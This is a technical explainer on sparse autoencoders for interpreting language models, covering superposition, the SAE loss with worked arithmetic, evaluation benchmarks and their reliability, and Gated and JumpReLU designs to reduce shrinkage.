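# Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Language Models: Better Training Methods and the Feasibility of Complete Feature Maps

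## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would a complete feature map be?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models, hoping that each entry will stand for one concept the model uses, such as Arabic script or a bug in a piece of code. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network computes by breaking it into parts people can understand. SAEs have been one of the field's main tools since 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of them in language processing alone.

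A complete feature map would list all of a model's concepts, in every layer, with a correct description of each. If one dictionary can list some of these concepts, a large enough set of dictionaries might provide the whole map. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hoped their work in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* was a step towards such a map, because it might let people rule out dangerous behaviour such as deception.

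### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation is a vector, an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and two kinds of activation matter most here. The first is the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The second is the output of MLP neurons. Most layers contain a feed-forward block, or MLP, whose hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the block's input and applies a simple nonlinear function to produce one number.

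Neurons seem like the natural units to interpret because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives concepts some tendency to line up with individual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis. Someone could apply a random linear transformation to its coordinates, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything.

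Even in the MLP, though, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

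### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered an explanation based on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model represents each feature (each unit of meaning) as a direction in activation space. The activation is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

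A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because an active feature slightly changes the reading along any direction that overlaps with its own.

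Whether features should share dimensions depends on how often they occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. One points up and the other down, and each is independently present with probability p. A decoder that reads positive numbers as the first feature and negative numbers as the second is wrong only when both are present and cancel. Its expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reading the other as absent gives an expected squared error of p. If each feature is present on one token in a hundred, sharing the dimension cuts the error by a factor of fifty.

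Elhage and colleagues showed that such arrangements can arise from training alone. They trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They thought it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

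If an MLP holds more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features are turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features. Bricken and colleagues found that training can also favor polysemantic neurons because they lower the loss. In their example, a model with one on-off neuron predicts the next token in four equally likely contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Because of this result, they stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and instead decomposed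 the activations of trained models.

### The network and its loss

Decomposing an activation is difficult because thousands of possible features must be inferred from only hundreds of coordinates. The problem becomes solvable if only a few features are active at once, and the word "sparse" refers to this assumption.

In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, an SAE takes in an activation x, a vector of n numbers, and computes

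$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first line is the encoder. Its output f is a list of m numbers, one for each latent. A latent is one entry in the dictionary, and m is the dictionary's size, or width, which is usually several times n. Each row of the m × n matrix W_e is a detector for one latent. The vector b_e adds an offset to each latent, which can act as a threshold. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off (zero) or positive.

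The second line is the decoder. The matrix W_d has n rows and m columns, and its columns are the dictionary directions, each of length one. The decoder multiplies each direction by the activity of its latent and sums the results. It then adds back b_d, a fixed baseline vector of n numbers that the encoder subtracted from x. The output, x̂, is the reconstruction, and x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

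Training adjusts both matrices and both offset vectors to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all latent activities times a constant λ (lambda) that the researcher picks. Without the penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of latents for every token. With it, each active latent adds to the loss. The researcher doesn't specify which concepts the latents should represent, and the loss doesn't measure meaning. The dictionary directions have a fixed length because otherwise the network could shrink every latent and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without changing the output.

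Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler version, in which the encoder and decoder share one matrix. Bricken and colleagues kept the two separate because they found that latents with similar dictionary directions learn detectors that are angled away from one another, which helps distinguish their concepts.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions spaced 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Let each detector equal its dictionary direction, with b_d = 0, every entry of b_e = −0.2, and λ = 0.4. One token has the activation x = (2.0, 0.3).

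| Latent | Detector applied to x | After the offset | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −0.74 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.26 | −1.46 | 0 |

Only latent 1 fires, so the decoder returns 1.8 × d₁ = (1.8, 0). The reconstruction error is (0.2, 0.3), and its squared length is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss for this token is 0.13 + 0.72 = 0.85.

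Latent 1 at about 2.17 and latent 2 at about 0.35 reconstruct x exactly, but their penalty is 0.4 × 2.52, or 1.01, so the cruder one-latent code has the lower loss. If λ is lowered to 0.1, the exact code has the lower loss, at 0.25 against 0.31. The number of latents that appear to be "in" an activation therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ. The L1 penalty also shrinks latent values, because it grows with their size as well as with the number of active latents. In this example, latent 1 came out at 1.8, although 2.0 would have fitted better. Later designs are meant to remove this shrinkage.

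Features interfere when two are present together. If the model adds d₁ and d₂ at strength 1 each, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Each of the two matching detectors then outputs 0.5, and after the offset each latent is 0.3 instead of 1. If all three features are equally strong, they cancel to zero, and, as Shi and colleagues note, no decoder of any kind could then distinguish this activation from one with no features present.

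### Describing a dictionary in numbers

The example has a dictionary size of 3. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and later dictionaries have reached tens of millions. Three other quantities appear in almost every paper.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. For the single token above it is 1.

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the natural spread of the activations:

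$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always returning the mean. A larger λ generally lowers both L0 and explained variance, so neither number is very informative without the other.

A dead latent is one that never or almost never fires. In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 never fired in 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The count depends on how much text one checks, since a latent for something very rare looks dead in a small sample. Latents that are truly dead waste capacity, so Bricken and colleagues restarted them during training, pointing each at an activation the SAE was reconstructing badly.

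### How a latent gets its label

Training produces latents that are numbered but not named. To name one, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records where the latent fires, and looks for what those places have in common. For example, latent 3450 in the dictionary of 4,096 fires on Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens that activate it but only 0.13% of the tokens in the data.

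That average covers a range, from 25% Arabic script among tokens where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. Reading only the strongest examples therefore makes a label look more accurate than it is, and Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to represent a single concept for this reason. "Arabic script" is a good label, but the latent also stays off on some instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fires instead.

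People can't read examples for thousands of latents, so language models do most of the labelling. The technique comes from work on single neurons, in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). A model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description. Then a model given only the description predicts how strongly the latent will fire on new passages. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and real activity.

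Cunningham and colleagues report scores for the first five latents of one dictionary, chosen only by their position in the list. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "parts of individual names, especially last names" scored 0.33. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than an uninformative description would score. The highest score, 0.57, was for a latent that responds to the number 5 and, weakly, to personal names. These scores are modest, but the case for SAEs at this stage was that the alternatives scored even lower.

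A high score can also mislead. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their model with its weights randomly shuffled, which destroys what the model had learned. The median automated score was higher than for the real model, because many of the latents each fired on a single token, which made them easy to describe. The real model's latents did better in human judgement and in tests of their effects on the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a label as a hypothesis that should predict a latent's activity on texts the labeller has not seen, including hard negatives, which resemble the concept but are not examples of it.

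Besides looking at what activates a latent, we can test how the latent affects the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution from the activation and ran the rest of the model, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. Because an SAE isn't trained on the model's output, agreement between what activates a latent and what it affects is evidence that the latent matches something the model uses.

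### Where the method came from

The idea comes from research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field described small patches of nature photographs as sums of learned patterns. They minimised squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on spread-out activity, and one penalty they tried was the absolute value that SAEs use today. The learned patterns were short, oriented edges and stripes, much like those that cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, which is the case that matters for superposition.

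Their algorithm solved a new optimisation problem for every image. An SAE instead uses a single pass through its encoder, which is cruder but takes much less compute. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot read, whereas an SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer and should have similar capabilities.

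*Toy Models of Superposition* suggested this kind of dictionary learning as a possible remedy in 2022, and two groups published full demonstrations in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their latents got better automated interpretability scores than single coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. This advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. The group also edited the model's behaviour on a task that involves identifying who receives an object in a sentence. Changing a few latents had as much effect as changing a larger number of principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

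Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of them rated neurons and latents for interpretability on a scale that runs to 14, without knowing which was which. The median rating was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not guess at a meaning. They then trained a second transformer from a different random start and applied the same method to it. The typical latent had a counterpart in the second model whose activity correlated with its own at 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. This suggests that latents are not just accidents of one training run, although both models learned from the same text, so the shared structure could come partly from the data.

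### Three meanings of "complete"

Whether anyone could build a complete feature map depends on what "complete" means. It could mean at least three things: that the dictionary reconstructs every activation, that it has a latent for every concept, or that people understand every latent correctly.

Reconstruction is the easiest to measure. Olshausen and Field used "complete code" to mean only that sums of their patterns could produce any image. Without sparsity this is trivial, because two latents for each coordinate of the activation, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, can reproduce every activation perfectly while explaining nothing. Reconstruction is therefore a meaningful test only when L0 is also low, and SAEs then fall short. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their model's MLP activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the reconstructions preserved 79% of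 the MLP's contribution to prediction with 4,096 latents and 94.5% with 131,072.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having a latent for every feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), the report on Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, gives the example of New York City. A dictionary with no latent for the city can still represent it by combining latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". Anyone searching the dictionary for New York City will wrongly conclude that the information is missing.

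Measuring coverage also requires a list of features to check against, and what belongs on that list depends on how a feature is defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, the list is endless and no dictionary could be complete. If a feature is a property that humans understand, the list omits properties a model has learned that people have not discovered. They leaned towards a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, the contents of the list are a fact about networks, but nobody has the list to check against.

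Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a complete list of features exists. They proposed that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return blurred versions of it. In the same paper, they doubted this because some features may form continuous families, more like a curved surface than a set of separate directions, in which case there may be no correct number of features. Their experiments did not settle the question, because larger dictionaries kept revealing additional, rarer latents, even for a model with only 512 neurons.

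Understanding can fail even when the other two succeed. Three of the 4,096 latents fire on base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. One fires mainly on the letters and another mainly on the digits. The third fires on strings that decode to readable text, but this became clear only on closer inspection. Until then it seemed to follow no rule, and "fires on some base64" would have been a true description of it. The reconstruction error would not have shown that this description was inadequate. We can also know when a latent fires without knowing what the model does with it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from the lowest, where something about the feature can be read from the activation, to the highest, where an account in terms of features predicts how the model will behave under changes the account was not fitted to.

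One test would assess reconstruction and understanding together. It would replace the latents' real activations with those a reader would predict from the written descriptions alone, then measure how well the model still works. Bricken and colleagues considered this test and calculated that, with a dictionary of 100,000 latents, a single passage of 4,096 tokens would have cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices.

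## How can anyone tell whether an autoencoder is faithful?

Researchers have no list of a model's real features to check an SAE's latents against, so they rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that should improve as a dictionary gets closer to those features. Since 2025, several groups have tested the proxies themselves, and some widely used ones did badly.

### Reconstruction and prediction loss

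Most papers that propose a new kind of SAE report explained variance, or the closely related mean squared error, at a fixed L0. But an SAE with a perfect score at a very low L0 can still be useless. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) considers an unlimited dictionary with a latent for every possible direction. It would reconstruct any activation with a single latent, but we would learn nothing from it about how the activations are structured.

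Explained variance also weights all errors of the same size equally, although a model may depend heavily on one direction and not at all on another. So researchers also run the model on the SAE's output and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They usually measure this with cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

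To turn the rise in loss into a percentage, many papers compare it with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here H_orig is the model's normal loss, H_SAE is its loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. A score of 100% means that using the SAE's output doesn't raise the loss. Bricken and colleagues scored their MLP dictionaries this way. In the residual stream, the same formula gives misleadingly high scores, because zeroing the stream erases everything the earlier layers have computed and makes the loss very large. For example, if zeroing adds 10 units of loss, an SAE that adds half a unit still scores 95%.

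Gao's group at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss. The group preferred to measure how much pretraining compute would produce a model with the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE in place was equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Both scores describe the same rise in loss. They differ so much because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small improvement near the end of training takes a great deal of compute.

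The compute figure is easier to interpret, but to calculate it you need to know how loss fell as compute increased for that family of models. It's also an average over ordinary text, like every score in this section so far, so it can hide failures on rare inputs.

### Scores for written descriptions

Asking a language model to predict how strongly a latent fires on every token takes a lot of computation, so most researchers now use less demanding tests that need only yes-or-no answers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In "detection", a language model reads a description of the latent and picks out the passages that contain a token on which it fires. In "fuzzing", researchers highlight some tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

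These tests can reward descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "fires on 'stop'" covers every case where the feature fires (high recall) but also many where it doesn't (low precision). It will still get a high automated score if the score depends mostly on recall. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

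Measuring precision with GPT-4 would have cost too much, so the group used Neuron to Graph, a program that describes a latent with short token patterns that can include wildcards. This let them run a cheap version of the test whose cost Bricken and colleagues had only estimated. They predicted each latent's activity from its pattern, decoded the predictions and fed the result to GPT-2 Small. The patterns accounted for more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens alone. Beating token pairs is a low bar, but token patterns can't express anything abstract, so better descriptions might account for much more.

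### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight scores and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They trained the SAEs on middle layers of two small open models, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the SAE's output in place |
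| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a description where a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can predict a labelled property such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent, such as "starts with S", stays off because a more specific one has taken over |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
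| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but spares other knowledge |

SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on the other scores. The clearest case was the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones so that the first latents have to reconstruct activations on their own. At an L0 below 100, it recovered less of the loss than most other designs. But on Gemma, at commonly used L0 values, it did best on five of the eight scores: absorption, RAVEL, probing, SCR and TPP.

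Increasing dictionary size also improved some measures and worsened others. Larger dictionaries generally recovered more of the loss and had latents that were easier to describe. But absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell in most designs. Someone who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone would often have picked one that was worse at separating concepts.

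Most of the benchmark's tasks are themselves proxies. The tasks that need labelled examples cover a tiny part of what a model represents, and simpler methods beat SAEs on several of them. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

### Random models and random dictionaries

A useful score should be low when the model has learned nothing for the SAE to find. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on transformers with randomized weights, as Bricken and colleagues had done with a one-layer model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original. In another they kept only the trained token embeddings, and in a third they used the model as it was before training. In a control,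 each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the embeddings didn't even identify the token.

For each SAE, the group scored descriptions of 100 latents. The control scored near chance, as expected. The other random models often scored about as well as the trained ones, and the gap was narrower in the larger models. Explained variance was often similar too. Loss-based scores can't be used for this comparison because a random model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

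One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word or topic is absent most of the time. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists a few active concepts and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same few concepts along new directions. An SAE can therefore find those concepts even though the network has computed nothing interesting. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make some inputs sparser, and the group did not determine which effect matters more.

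Latents from the random models, however, tended to fire on one particular token, such as "small" or "papers". In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad latents still had accurate descriptions. The experiment therefore shows that an average description score doesn't distinguish word detectors from abstract concepts. As the group acknowledges, it doesn't show that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

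Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They had noticed that in the first 5% of one training run, explained variance reached 0.80 (it ended at 0.86), while most dictionary directions barely moved from their random starting points. So they trained three restricted SAEs. One had random dictionary directions that never changed, one had random detectors that never changed, and a "soft-frozen" one had to keep each dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The results below are for one design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

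| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen detectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version came within 0.03 of the trained SAE's score of 0.90 on automated descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. In their own significance tests, across three layers of two models, the trained SAE beat the soft-frozen version in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL.

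The soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point, while a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore still change the directions a lot. When the group raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, but the one-latent probing score was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE.

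The experiment is still valuable because it provides a baseline for judging scores. An SAE with random directions scored 0.55 on RAVEL, which makes a score of 0.72 much less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero. In probing, a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that track a given property by chance.

### Data with known features

No list of a language model's true features exists, but researchers can test SAEs on synthetic data whose features they know. Korznikov and colleagues generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct L0, and counted a feature as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, three of the SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but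 found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which activates the same number of latents on every input, found 99.9%, so the task was solvable.

They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the others found 7–9%, nearly all among the most common. TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models, where its handicapped versions again came close to the trained one.

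*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 form trees in which a feature can be active only if its more general parent is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a real dictionary is probably also smaller than the number of features in the model. The benchmark scores an SAE by pairing latents with true features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, then taking the average. A separate score measures whether each latent fires when its feature is present.

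Matryoshka SAEs again had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what is left. They reconstructed well but had poor latents, because they fit the interference between overlapping features without learning the features themselves. Every activation in this test is a sum of fixed directions, as SAEs assume. A design that fails here is therefore unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds might still fail if real features have a different form.

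Researchers can also use known features to test the scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six scores from SAEBench, which he had helped to build. He trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data and added a perfect one that had the true directions and always fired correctly. With the usual setting of ten deleted latents, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR. TPP scores had essentially no correlation (−0.03) with how well the latents matched the true features. Sparse probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts the SAE had room to represent, but it often gave imperfect SAEs near-perfect scores. When 16 latents were used to detect a single feature, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate, although their average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

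On a real model, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 deleted latents, TPP averaged 0.094, but two single runs had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. With 500 deleted latents, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. The most reliable score was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. But when he compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, he could confidently tell them apart on only 7 of 34 measurements, 4 of which measured reconstruction.

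This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five scores on which they led. The wider finding still holds, because they also led on probing and on the synthetic data. But small improvements in a single SAEBench score are often noise.

### A statistical certificate

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a guarantee instead of a score. They replace a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, as in the loss-based tests, and use the result to put an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text. With high probability,

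$$R(M) \le \hat{R}_{\text{SAE}} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \text{sampling margin}$$

R(M) is the original model's expected loss. The first term on the right is the measured loss with the SAE in place, using only the latents that fired on a separate body of text. The second, ε̂, is the average difference in loss that the SAE makes. The third is a penalty for latents outside that set firing on new text, where η̂ is how often this happens and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. The margin shrinks as the test sample grows.

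For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the first three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits. With 10,000 test sequences, the margin brings the limit to 7.9 bits, while the model's measured loss is 5.3 bits. The certificate counts as informative if the limit is below 17 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

The guarantee holds only if the model and the SAE stay fixed and the test sequences are independent samples from the same source as the text the guarantee covers. It therefore doesn't extend to unusual prompts. To keep the loss finite, the method mixes the model's predictions equally with a uniform distribution.

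GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B all passed in at least one layer. In Llama, layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 failed and would fail with any amount of test data. These failures could be partly due to the method, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents regardless of how the SAE was trained to select them.

Passing means little by itself. Layer 20 of Llama passed, but inserting the SAE there left the model's most likely next token unchanged only 36% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. Testing the original model directly also gives a tighter limit on its loss, and needs no SAE. The certificate is more useful for diagnosis, because its separate terms show whether the problem is in the reconstruction or in latents missing from the restricted set. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that it covers only prediction, not what any latent means.

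### What a good score establishes

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that people often conflate when they call an SAE good. Recoverability means the SAE finds the features that really exist. Semantic interpretability means a description correctly predicts how a latent behaves, and behavioural utility means the latents help with some task. Mechanistic faithfulness means the model itself computes with the features as an explanation proposes.

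Only synthetic data provides a direct test of recoverability. A good description score is evidence of interpretability if the test includes hard negatives, such as "stop" without "don't". Success on a task is evidence of utility if simpler methods had the same information and did worse. A small rise in loss shows that the reconstruction keeps most of what the later layers need to predict ordinary text. This is necessary for a faithful account, but it doesn't show whether any single latent is a unit the model uses.

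Evidence about mechanism has to come from interventions, and these need care. Suppose a researcher changes the latents from f to f′ and feeds the decoder's output to the model. This also removes the reconstruction error, so any change in behaviour could come from the missing error instead of the edit. The remedy is to add only the difference to the original activation:

$$x' = x + W_d(f' - f)$$

An edit can reliably change a model's answer without showing how the model normally produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which changing an activation along one direction had this effect. The direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first part to the second, so it changed the answer through a route the model had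 not been using. Conversely, deleting a latent that the model does use may change nothing if the model has another route to the same answer.

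## How should an autoencoder enforce sparsity?

The L1 penalty makes active latents too weak, which researchers call shrinkage, and one line of algebra shows by how much. Take a latent whose dictionary direction matches a feature exactly, and suppose the feature is present with strength a. If the latent has the value f, its share of the loss is (a − f)² + λf. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

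$$-2(a - f) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

So the latent comes out too low by λ/2, even though it could reconstruct the feature perfectly. With λ = 1, a true value of 1 becomes ½. Strong and weak features lose the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share, and any feature weaker than λ/2 disappears.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the problem to using the encoder's output for two purposes. A latent above zero indicates that a feature is present, and the latent's size indicates how strong the feature is. The sparsity penalty is needed to detect which features are present, but it also biases the estimates of their strength.

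A ReLU encoder can't easily remove false activations without also shrinking genuine ones. Suppose interference from other features gives a latent a pre-activation (its value before the nonlinear function) of 0.3 on tokens where its own feature is absent. ReLU leaves this value unchanged because it is positive. Lowering the latent's offset by 0.3 removes these false activations, but it also subtracts 0.3 from every genuine activation. The newer designs all remove weak values while leaving strong ones at full size.

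### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan's group gave detection and measurement separate formulas:

$$f = \mathbf{1}\big[W_g(x - b_d) + b_g > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_m(x - b_d) + b_m\big)$$

The first factor is a gate, which is 1 or 0 for each latent, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Each row of W_m is the matching row of W_g multiplied by a learned positive number, which avoids doubling the size of the encoder.

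A gate is a step function. It is flat on both sides of the jump, so its derivative is zero and gradient descent can't train it. The group therefore trained the gate through its input, π = W_g(x − b_d) + b_g:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\|_2^2$$

The L1 penalty now applies only to the gate. The last term is the error when the decoder reconstructs x from the gate's positive inputs alone. It stops the penalty from closing every gate. "Frozen" means this term doesn't update the decoder, so the shrunken values can't distort the dictionary directions. Performance fell when the group removed this restriction.

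At many sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to recover the same share of the model's loss. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more compute per training step, so the ordinary SAEs in the comparison had 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs' reconstructions were also no longer too small. Human raters who didn't know which design a latent came from found the Gated latents about as interpretable as the others.

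Removing shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. When the group froze an ordinary SAE's directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent, the shrinkage went away but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. The L1 penalty had apparently also made the directions worse, which this correction could not fix.

### JumpReLU SAEs

A Gated SAE with shared rows is mathematically equivalent to an SAE with a single encoder and a different activation function:

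$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

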